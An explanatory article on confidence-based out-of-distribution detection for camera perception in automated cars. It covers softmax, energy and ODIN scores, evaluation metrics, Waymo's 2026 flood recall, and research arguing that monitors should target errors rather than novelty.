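# Reliability of confidence-based out-of-distribution detection for perception in autonomous driving

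## Camera perception, classifier confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. An input from the same distribution as the training data is called in-distribution. For an automated car's cameras, OOD inputs might be images of a sofa in the lane, a deer on the verge or a street in a snowstorm, if the training images contained nothing of the kind. The perception network still produces an output for such an image, and the car uses that output to plan its path.

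A common safeguard treats an input as unfamiliar and raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low. It misses any unfamiliar input that the network misclassifies with high confidence. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading network of that time labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a road-user classifier that labels a deer "car".

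### What the network computes from an image

The simplest perception task is image classification, in which a network assigns one label to a picture. In driving research the picture is often a small crop around a single road user. Nitsch and colleagues cut patches showing cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians out of KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and trained a network to label each patch. An object detector has to find the road users first. This is a network that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them, usually with a score for each box.

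In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class to every pixel, producing a map of the scene divided into regions such as road, pavement, sky and car. Unlike boxes, which suit countable objects, a pixel map also covers things like drivable road, for which a box makes little sense.

All of these tasks use a list of classes fixed before training. The best-known list in road-scene work comes from *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* by Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016). They filmed streets in 50 cities, most of them German, and had 5,000 images labelled in detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image. They defined 30 classes and kept 19 for evaluation, dropping those that were too rare. Eight cover people and vehicles: car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, person and rider (such as someone on a bicycle). The other eleven cover the surroundings: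 road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, vegetation, terrain and sky. A standard Cityscapes network assigns one of these 19 classes to every pixel. It has no option for "none of the above", which Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, give as the reason such networks handle unknown objects badly.

Part of the "void" label in Cityscapes covers movable things that fit no other class, such as animals, luggage, rubbish bins, buggies and chairs. Void pixels count toward neither the training loss nor the evaluation score, so a Cityscapes network may have processed a fair number of images containing dogs without any correction to how it classified them. A novel class, meaning a kind of object outside the classes the network was trained to recognise, may therefore still have appeared in the training images.

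An image can also be OOD when every object in it belongs to a known class. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record Cityscapes in heavy rain or snow, so a picture of ordinary cars in a blizzard is OOD for a network trained on that dataset.

Commercial systems no longer consist mainly of separate classifiers, though many still identify objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs objects, their attributes and "embeddings", learned vectors of numbers that other parts of the system can use. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. "End-to-end" usually means that one trained model turns sensor data into driving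 decisions. Such a model can also output objects, as Waymo's research model EMMA does, but it doesn't have to. Without class outputs, there is no classifier confidence for a safeguard to use.

### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit. A logit can be positive or negative, and a larger one counts more strongly in favour of its class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. For logits z₁ to z_K, the output for class i is

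p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, car, truck and pedestrian, and computes the logits 8, 3 and 1 for a picture. The exponentials of these logits are about 2,981, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to about 3,004. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.992 for "car", 0.007 for "truck" and 0.001 for "pedestrian". The 0.992 is easily mistaken for a 99% chance that the picture shows a car.

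Now suppose the picture shows a deer but the logits are the same. The output for "car" is again 0.992. The classifier has no output for "deer", and its three outputs always sum to one, so 0.992 means only that "car" fits much better than "truck" or "pedestrian". Softmax also doesn't preserve how well "car" fits in absolute terms, because only the differences between logits matter. Logits of −2, −7 and −9 also give 0.992, although each is ten lower than before.

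The exponential also makes high values easy to reach. With a car logit of 5 instead of 8, the output for "car" would still be 0.87. All three logits would have to be equal to give a third for each class, the undecided answer one might hope for with a deer.

In segmentation the same calculation runs at every pixel, with 19 logits in the case of Cityscapes.

### The Hendrycks–Gimpel baseline

A confidence score is a number computed from a classifier's outputs that is meant to be high when the classifier's prediction can be trusted. The simplest score is the largest softmax output, and later methods compute other scores from the same network. A novelty detector is a rule that flags an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) when a score crosses a threshold.

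Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple rule that flags an input if its largest softmax output falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the rule flags a picture that scores 0.87 and accepts the deer at 0.992. It works on an existing classifier without retraining, which probably explains much of its popularity.

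Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper appeared at a conference in 2017. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to that year, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining it. The latter survey also describes their rule as still not trivial to beat. The neighbouring fields of anomaly, novelty and outlier detection have similar aims, and road-scene papers mostly use the term "anomalies".

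Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether confidence scores can identify unfamiliar inputs by giving classifiers trained on one dataset examples from another. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then given photographs of scenes. It assigned a higher confidence score to a random CIFAR-10 test picture than to a random scene about 95% of the time.

The scenes still received 72% confidence on average, and random noise given to a classifier of handwritten digits received 91%. The noise mostly ranked below real digits because the digits scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim is therefore about ranking, and they say that the softmax output is a misleading measure of confidence on its own.

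Ranking inputs by confidence can also fail. A network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% in its tags for blog text. Newspaper words received higher confidence than blog words only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the blog text was unusually close to the training data.

### Misses, false alarms and the measures built on them

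The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that the novelty detector accepts as normal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Raising the confidence threshold makes the detector flag more inputs, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Since each threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers mostly report summary measures.

A hypothetical test set has 20 in-distribution pictures and 5 OOD ones. The OOD pictures score 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.96. Six of the in-distribution pictures score 0.55, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95, and the other fourteen score above 0.97.

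AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input has a higher confidence score than a random OOD input. The pairwise figure from the CIFAR-10 experiment is an AUROC. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, and the in-distribution input scores higher in 89 of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

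To calculate average precision, the inputs are ranked from lowest to highest confidence. The precision at each OOD input is the share of OOD inputs among all inputs up to and including that rank, and average precision is the mean of these values. Here the OOD pictures rank 1, 3, 4, 7 and 11, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/7 and 5/11, and their mean is 0.69. Many papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR or AuPRC), which is nearly the same.

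Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how rare the OOD inputs are. If the example had a hundred times as many in-distribution pictures with the same spread of scores, its AUROC would still be 0.89, but its average precision would drop to 0.21. This matters for road scenes, where anomalous pixels can be rare. They make up 0.23% of the pixels in one set of validation images from the Fishyscapes benchmark, according to Chan and colleagues. Blum and colleagues, who created the benchmark, therefore rank methods by average precision.

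FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, causes confusion because two research communities define "positive" differently.

Image classification studies usually treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass and report the share of OOD images that also pass, which is a miss rate. In the example, a threshold just below 0.75 lets through 19 of the 20 normal pictures. It also lets through the OOD pictures at 0.88 and 0.96, so FPR95 under this convention is 40%.

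Road-anomaly benchmarks reverse this convention. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021) treats anomalous pixels as the positives and all others as the negatives. The threshold is set to flag 95% of the anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of normal pixels also flagged, a false-alarm rate. With only five anomalous pictures, reaching 95% means flagging all five, so the threshold must sit just above 0.96. Six of the 20 normal pictures fall below it, so FPR95 under this convention is 30%.

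So two published FPR95 figures may not be comparable. Liang and colleagues measured 34.7% for the Hendrycks–Gimpel softmax rule on one pair of image datasets, meaning that about a third of the OOD images went undetected. The AUROC for that pair looks much better, at 95.3%. *OoDDINO* (2025), a road-anomaly method, reports an FPR95 of 0.06% on the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, but there the figure is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged. The fair comparison is with the 40.5% that Chan and colleagues measured in 2021 for the same softmax rule, using the road definition, on Lost & Found validation images. Scores on this benchmark have clearly improved a lot since then, though each holds only for the anomalies in the test set.

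### What a car can do after an alarm

A runtime monitor checks a perception system during driving and raises an alarm when the system's output should not be trusted. A novelty detector can serve as a runtime monitor if the car has a better option than continuing to drive as normal.

Slowing down is the mildest response. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 50 to 35 km/h roughly halves it. The camera also takes more pictures of the object, from closer up, before the car reaches it.

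The car can also give more weight to another sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. This helps a lot with a sofa in the lane, since lidar can register a solid object without identifying it. But Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner point out in their 2022 survey, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, that rain, snow and fog heavily affect lidar data, and that the usual lidar object detectors are also limited to a fixed list of classes.

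Waymo's cars also have a separate validation layer that checks every planned path and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic law or risk a collision. Whether this layer would catch a mislabelled object presumably depends on how much it relies on the same perception output.

An automated car can hand over control only if a driver is available. At Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, the car drives itself under certain conditions while a person stays ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* quotes the SAE standard, under which the system issues a "request to intervene" when it meets a situation it may not be able to resolve alone. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in the text hosted by MarkLines, sets rules for this handover and requires the system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond.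 But a car at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in under three seconds, so a handover is better suited to gradual changes, such as thickening fog, than to a sudden obstacle, such as a sofa in the road.

As a last resort, the vehicle stops and enters a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. On a motorway, the vehicle might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle might halt on the spot.

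How safe a stop is depends on where it happens. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal that ranks stopping places from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot. ISO 23793-1 (2024) covers only the simpler manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A car stopped in a live lane is a hazard to traffic approaching from behind, so far more false alarms are acceptable from a monitor that only slows the car than from one that stops it. Lowering the confidence threshold would reduce unnecessary stops but let more OOD inputs through.

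## Novel inputs, wrong predictions and dangerous situations

A runtime monitor might be meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, wrong predictions, or dangerous situations. These often coincide, as when a network labels a deer in the lane as a car, but each can also occur alone.

Novel inputs, wrong predictions and dangerous situations can each occur without the others. If a network's training images contain no snow, a snow-covered parked car is a novel input, but if the network labels it "car", the prediction is right and nobody is at risk. If the network labels an ordinary bus on the far side of the road "truck", the prediction is wrong, but the input is not novel and there is probably no danger. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021) gives overtaking a cyclist as an example of a familiar situation that could end in a collision.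 Overtaking stays risky even when the network labels the cyclist correctly. The paper's example of a novel but safe situation is an open level crossing that the system has never encountered and can safely drive over.

A network can misclassify even the images it was trained on, and no definition of novelty covers those images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) report that one of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

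### Kinds of novelty

A network has no correct label for an object of a novel class, such as a sofa in the lane. It may still correctly label an object of a known class with a new appearance, such as a cargo bicycle if it was trained on ordinary bicycles. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier for apes and bears. The label "ape" is still correct for an ape of a breed missing from the training data, but neither label fits a meerkat.

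An image can also be degraded when the street is ordinary. Breitenstein and colleagues list a low sun that blinds the camera, dead pixels and a leaf on the windscreen. US regulators have investigated Tesla's cars over poor camera visibility.

An input can also be novel because a known object is in an unusual place, such as a tree lying across the street after a storm. "Vegetation" is the correct Cityscapes label for the tree, and a picture of it alone might look normal. Only its place in the scene is new, so a classifier that works on small crops is unlikely to detect the novelty.

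The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the pictures become OOD, or whether a dog in the most washed-out ones should still be labeled a dog.

The category of a novel input doesn't determine its confidence score, which depends on where the input lands among the network's learned features. In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested softmax-based detection on an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes and three clusters of outliers. It could not detect the cluster that lay far from all the training data, and it missed 39% of the outliers overall with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal points. A snow-covered car is a familiar object with a new appearance, but it might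 land between "car" and "truck", where softmax confidence is low, or far out on the "car" side, where it is high.

### Hard cases on the road

An overturned lorry belongs to a known class but looks unfamiliar, and it is usually in an unexpected place too. Labelling it "truck" is correct but does not make the situation safe, because a system that expects trucks to move along their lane might still predict that this one will drive off.

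A person in a dinosaur costume is a novel input, but the prediction is correct if the network classifies them as a person. If it classifies them as a stationary object instead, the car may not allow for them stepping off the kerb.

A pedestrian printed on the side of a bus can cause a wrong prediction even though the figure itself isn't novel. It resembles the pedestrians in the training data, and may be better lit than most of them, so a network may well label it "person" with high confidence. Only its position, flat against a bus, is unusual. The main danger is that the car might brake hard when no one is there.

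A plastic bag and a concrete block are both novel classes for a standard Cityscapes network and could easily receive the same novelty score. The car can drive over the bag, and braking hard for it might cause a rear-end collision. Hitting the block, however, could wreck the car. The two objects differ in weight and hardness, which neither a novelty score nor an error count measures.

A flooded road is harder to classify. The road is still there under the water, so "road" is a defensible label, but it is useless to a planner that treats areas labeled "road" as safe to drive on.

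### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi entered floodwater in San Antonio and ended up in Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo then recalled the driving software of 3,791 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 6 May, Waymo wrote that the car, on a road with a 40 mph limit, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect as the car's potential to slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a lane that might be impassable.

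The filing describes a wrong decision made after the car had detected the water, but it doesn't explain that decision because Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The word "potentially" also leaves open a subtler perception error, such as underestimating the depth. In either case, an alarm that something unusual lay ahead would probably have added little, since the car had already slowed down for the water and slowing down was not enough.

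As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. In May a car in Atlanta still drove onto a flooded road. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the National Weather Service had not yet issued any of the flood alerts that Waymo monitors. One passenger whose car got stuck there told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that it had picked the lane with more water, and was surprised that it could not sense the water ahead. Waymo told the newspaper it would improve its system's ability to "detect and avoid" flash floods, so detection may have been part of the problem in Atlanta.

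The opposite error also occurred. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the road that human drivers crossed without trouble. A monitor that only flagged standing water would not distinguish this case from the one in San Antonio.

Recall filings do not always distinguish perception errors from decision-making errors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted in July, Waymo attributed driving at speed through motorway construction zones to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

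### The case for judging monitors by errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real job is to catch the network's errors. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it classifies correctly,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true label of input x. Everything else is "out-of-model-scope", and a perfect monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Retraining the network changes the set, whereas the ideal novelty detector depends only on the task and the training data. On this view, novelty is a stand-in for error. Researchers have little reason to test against a stand-in when the labels in their test data show which predictions were wrong.

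The experiments tested how good the stand-in is, using networks trained on three small-image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. Each dataset was paired with nine OOD sets. Three contained novel classes, three contained the normal test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. Two network designs were tested, for a total of 54 scenarios.

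Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every normal one. In most of the novel-class scenarios, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors because the network also misclassified some normal images. In the other scenarios, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

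The 7% depends heavily on the mix of pictures. Suppose a network is 94% accurate on 10,000 normal pictures and is also given 10,000 pictures of novel classes, all of which it misclassifies. A perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With only 10 novel pictures, it catches 10 of 610 errors, or under 2%. Novel objects are rare on most roads, so a perfect novelty detector could easily miss more errors than it catches.

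Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, and which one looked best also depended on the target. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training data, caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at catching OOD inputs.

Later papers make the same argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is novel. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, also treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

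### Softmax against the alternatives

Jaeger and colleagues similarly complain that researchers usually promise OOD detection will catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a score separates one dataset from another, almost always using novel classes. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides but no road scenes. The failures came from ordinary test images, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, unseen varieties of known classes, and novel classes. Their measure, AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve), is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds.

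No published alternative beat softmax confidence across this range. The best score was usually the plain softmax maximum or a version averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. Scores designed for OOD detection did best only on novel classes, and mostly on those from a completely different context.

One such score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. On unseen varieties of known classes in the BREEDS collection, the average error rate was 10.5% with softmax and 15.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. When a CIFAR-100 network also received pictures of novel classes from TinyImageNet, the average error rate was 25.5% with softmax and 22.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues excluded normal pictures that the network had misclassified from their novel-class tests, so these tests are close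 to ordinary OOD detection.

Rounding can make softmax confidence less useful for detecting wrong predictions. On one network, 32-bit arithmetic rounded the top softmax output to exactly 1 for 82% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, so those pictures could not be ranked against each other. The chance that a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one was 95% with 64-bit arithmetic, 86% with 32-bit and 69% with 16-bit. This matters for any car computer that calculates softmax at low precision to save time.

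The same research group has since criticized the measure. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed that a few wrong predictions with very high confidence can dominate AURC. They proposed averaging the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. With this change, the top three scores were different on five of six datasets, so the exact order in the 2022 study deserves little weight.

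The broader finding has held up better. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares, 2025) again found that simple probability-based scores were best at catching misclassifications, on two main types of image network. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at this task, though in a medical benchmark under distribution shift no single score was best in every case.

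A monitor could also use two scores, an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for novelty and another for likely errors, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this design and found that softmax was still a strong choice when only one score was used. Adding an OOD score helped noticeably with images very different from the training data but hardly at all with similar ones.

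Their main measures use the best pair of thresholds for each test set, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. A more realistic trial fixed the thresholds beforehand, using different OOD pictures. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of normal pictures correctly accepted, was 24.4 with softmax alone and 26.0 with both scores. The best thresholds for that test would have given 31.9, so choosing them in advance lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

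All of these comparisons count every error equally, which is a weakness for driving. Labelling a bus "truck" counts as much as labelling a pedestrian "road". Traub and colleagues' measure can give errors different weights, but someone would still have to decide how much worse it is to mislabel the pedestrian.

### Why flag a novel input when the prediction is right?

A network may label a novel input correctly by luck. If it was 99% accurate in testing, that figure applies only to the kinds of input in the test. It doesn't show how reliably the network recognizes people in dinosaur costumes, even if the network gets the first one right. The label might change in the next frame, when the person turns round.

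The car also needs more than a correct label. A network can correctly call an overturned lorry a truck while another part of the system misjudges its length or predicts that it will move. If a monitor is evaluated only on label errors, flagging that lorry counts as a false alarm.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that could make "right by luck" more precise. The monitor checks whether the internal features that the network's output normally relies on are present. If they are missing, it discards the prediction, even if the image looks plausible and the output is confident. Like Guérin and colleagues, the paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", but its definition differs because a correct prediction can also fail the check.

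Novel inputs are also useful to developers. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest detecting them in recorded drives to select new training data. A false alarm in that setting wastes some labelling time but endangers nobody.

False alarms do more harm in a moving car, and Guérin and colleagues note that rejecting correct predictions makes a system less available. Novelty alone therefore seems enough reason to save the recording or slow down a little, but stopping in a live lane also requires evidence of danger.

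## Confidence scores and the assumption behind them

The Hendrycks–Gimpel rule and later alternatives use different formulas, but they all rely on the assumption that unfamiliar objects produce weaker or less consistent responses than familiar ones.

### Scores from a single set of logits

For a picture with logits z₁ to z_K and softmax outputs p₁ to p_K, the Hendrycks–Gimpel score is

S_softmax = max p_i.

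Entropy takes all the outputs into account:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

Entropy is 0 when one class has an output of 1 and log K when all K classes have equal outputs, so a high value signals a novel input. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a related measure of how far the outputs are from an even split, and its results closely tracked those of the highest softmax output. This is expected, because a top output near 1 leaves almost nothing for the other classes.

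The highest logit leaves out the softmax step:

S_logit = max z_i.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the highest logit as the score because softmax confidence can be low for an ordinary picture if two classes look alike. Suppose a classifier has separate classes for vans and minibuses, and a van gets a logit of 8 for both and 1 for "pedestrian". Softmax gives each vehicle class just under 0.5, which can look like a sign of novelty, but the highest logit is still 8. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average AUROC was 90.1% with softmax and 90.2% with the highest logit. On scene photographs with 365 classes, the gap was much larger, with averages of 76.0% and 85.8%.

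Using the highest logit as the confidence score leaves out the other classes' logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a weakness and reports that a softmax score usually separates familiar from unfamiliar images better, so the best choice probably depends on the model.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that includes every logit. They borrowed the term "energy" from physics and use its negative, so that a high value means familiar:

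−E = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The largest logit dominates this sum. Negative energy is at least as high as the largest logit and at most log K above it, where log K is about 2.9 for the 19 Cityscapes classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) therefore treats energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit, which explains why the two scores behave alike.

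Liu and colleagues also showed how energy relates to softmax confidence:

log S_softmax = S_logit − (−E).

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar pictures, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

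With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures, the energy score reduced the average miss rate across six sets of OOD pictures from 51% to 33%. It was not clearly better at ranking pictures in general, since the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

### ODIN

Liang and colleagues developed ODIN, which changes the softmax calculation in two ways. It first divides the logits by a "temperature" T:

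S_i(x; T) = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

At a temperature of 1,000, the softmax outputs are almost equal, and their small differences depend on the average gap between the top logit and the others. Ordinary softmax confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits. For a dog picture from CIFAR-10, the "dog" logit was close to "cat" but far above "truck". The distance to "truck" increases the average gap but has little effect on ordinary softmax confidence.

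ODIN also changes the picture x slightly before scoring it. It shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top softmax output:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max S_i(x; T)).

The score is the top output for the altered image. The alteration raises the score most where the output is most sensitive to the pixels, and Liang and colleagues measured greater sensitivity for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images. Dietterich and Guyer did not see scores rise more for familiar images than for OOD images in their experiments.

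On the pair of datasets where the softmax rule missed 34.7% of OOD pictures, ODIN missed 4.3%. Liang and colleagues had tuned T and ε on 1,000 pictures from each OOD dataset, which a carmaker could not do for objects nobody has anticipated, though they report that the choice of tuning pictures mattered little. ODIN helped much less when the novel objects resembled the known ones. With 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes treated as known and the other 20 as novel, the miss rate on one network fell only from 84% to 81%.

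### Averages over several predictions

Many different networks can fit the same training data. They should agree on pictures like those in the data but may disagree elsewhere, and any single one can still have a softmax output near 1. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a cheap way to sample such alternatives. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. They keep it on after training, run the same picture through the network M times and average the results:

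p̄_i = (p_i⁽¹⁾ + … + p_i⁽ᴹ⁾) / M.

If half the passes give 0.99 for "car" and the other half give 0.01, the average is 0.5. A novelty detector can then use the highest average output or the entropy of the averages.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) averages the predictions of separate networks, usually five, each trained from different random starting values. The paper compares this method with dropout by training on handwritten digits and testing on letters. Adding networks raised the entropy of the predictions for letters much faster than adding dropout passes did, and dropout still gave near-certain predictions for some letters.

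The networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Averaging lowers confidence only where the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same digits have presumably all learned to label a vertical stroke "1".

### Three pictures compared

Suppose the classifier with the classes car, truck and pedestrian processes three pictures. One shows an ordinary car, and the other two show novel objects, a sofa and a horse-drawn carriage. It labels all three "car".

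| Score | Car (8, 3, 1) | Sofa (3, −2, −4) | Carriage (9, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax output | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Entropy (high = novel) | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| Highest logit | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Negative energy | 8.01 | 3.01 | 9.00 |
| Softmax output at T = 1,000 | 0.3347 | 0.3347 | 0.3350 |

Each of the sofa's logits is five lower than the corresponding logit for the car. The gaps between logits within each picture are therefore the same, so both pictures get the same softmax probabilities and entropy, even at a higher temperature. A threshold of 5 on the highest logit or on negative energy accepts the car and flags the sofa.

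Every row rates the carriage as more familiar than the car, so no threshold on any of these scores accepts the car and flags the carriage. ODIN's pixel shift might separate them if it raised the car's score more than the carriage's. Averaging the outputs of several networks or dropout passes might also separate them if those outputs differed for the carriage. If they all give about the same logits, the average is about as confident as each one.

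Real networks may not behave like the sofa example. The training loss depends only on the softmax outputs, so training does not directly set the overall level of the logits. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, the weights that produce the logits summed to almost zero across the classes. The logits of such a network sum to a nearly constant value, so two pictures with equal gaps between their logits would also have equal logits. The highest logit would then carry the same information as the average gap and rank pictures in the same order as softmax at a very high temperature.

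### The argument for confidence-based detection

The last layer before the logits contains features, numbers that respond to patterns in the picture. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features, usually plus a constant. The case for using confidence to detect novel objects then has four steps:

1. The network has learned features that respond to the known classes, such as wheels and windscreens for "car".
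2. An object of a novel class activates few of these features.
3. Its logits are therefore lower than those of known objects.
4. A threshold can therefore separate novel objects from known ones.

Softmax confidence also falls when features weaken, though slowly at first. If the car's features were half as strong and the logits had no constant terms, the logits would be 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and the softmax output for "car" would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. At a quarter of the strength, it would be 0.68.

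In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length of its feature vectors, a measure of the features' overall strength. At the start of training, the vectors were about equally long for the six known classes and the four held-out ones, but they grew much longer for the known classes as training went on.

Vaze and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Longer feature vectors reduce the loss on images that the network classifies correctly, while shorter ones reduce it on uncertain images, where the prediction may be wrong. If the network treats a novel object like an uncertain training image, the object will also get a short vector. Vector length alone worked remarkably well as a novelty score.

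### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that the highest-logit score mainly detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this view, a sofa gets a low score because it has no wheels or windscreen. Its cushions hardly affect the score because the network never had to learn a feature for them.

In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of known classes had about ten strongly active features on average, and pictures of novel classes had about six.

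They then checked whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background. They trained another network on eight classes, including bicycle, dog and train, and held out seven, including car, bus and sofa. In pictures of the known classes, they blurred the object, left the background sharp and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakened under blurring and had a positive weight for the class normally supports that class.

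For the novel picture with the lowest top logit, weak supporting features lowered that logit by 6.2 compared with the average for the class. The other features tied to the object lowered it by only 1.3 in total. Across all 857 novel pictures, the supporting features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the highest logit would detect novel objects better than the Mahalanobis distance, which includes features irrelevant to the class in question. On CIFAR-10, the logit had an AUROC of 0.88 and the distance 0.60, although the distance could have done badly for other reasons. They expected that hiding a known object would make it look novel. Consistent with this, blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing, but almost any score that depends on recognising the object would probably show the same effect.

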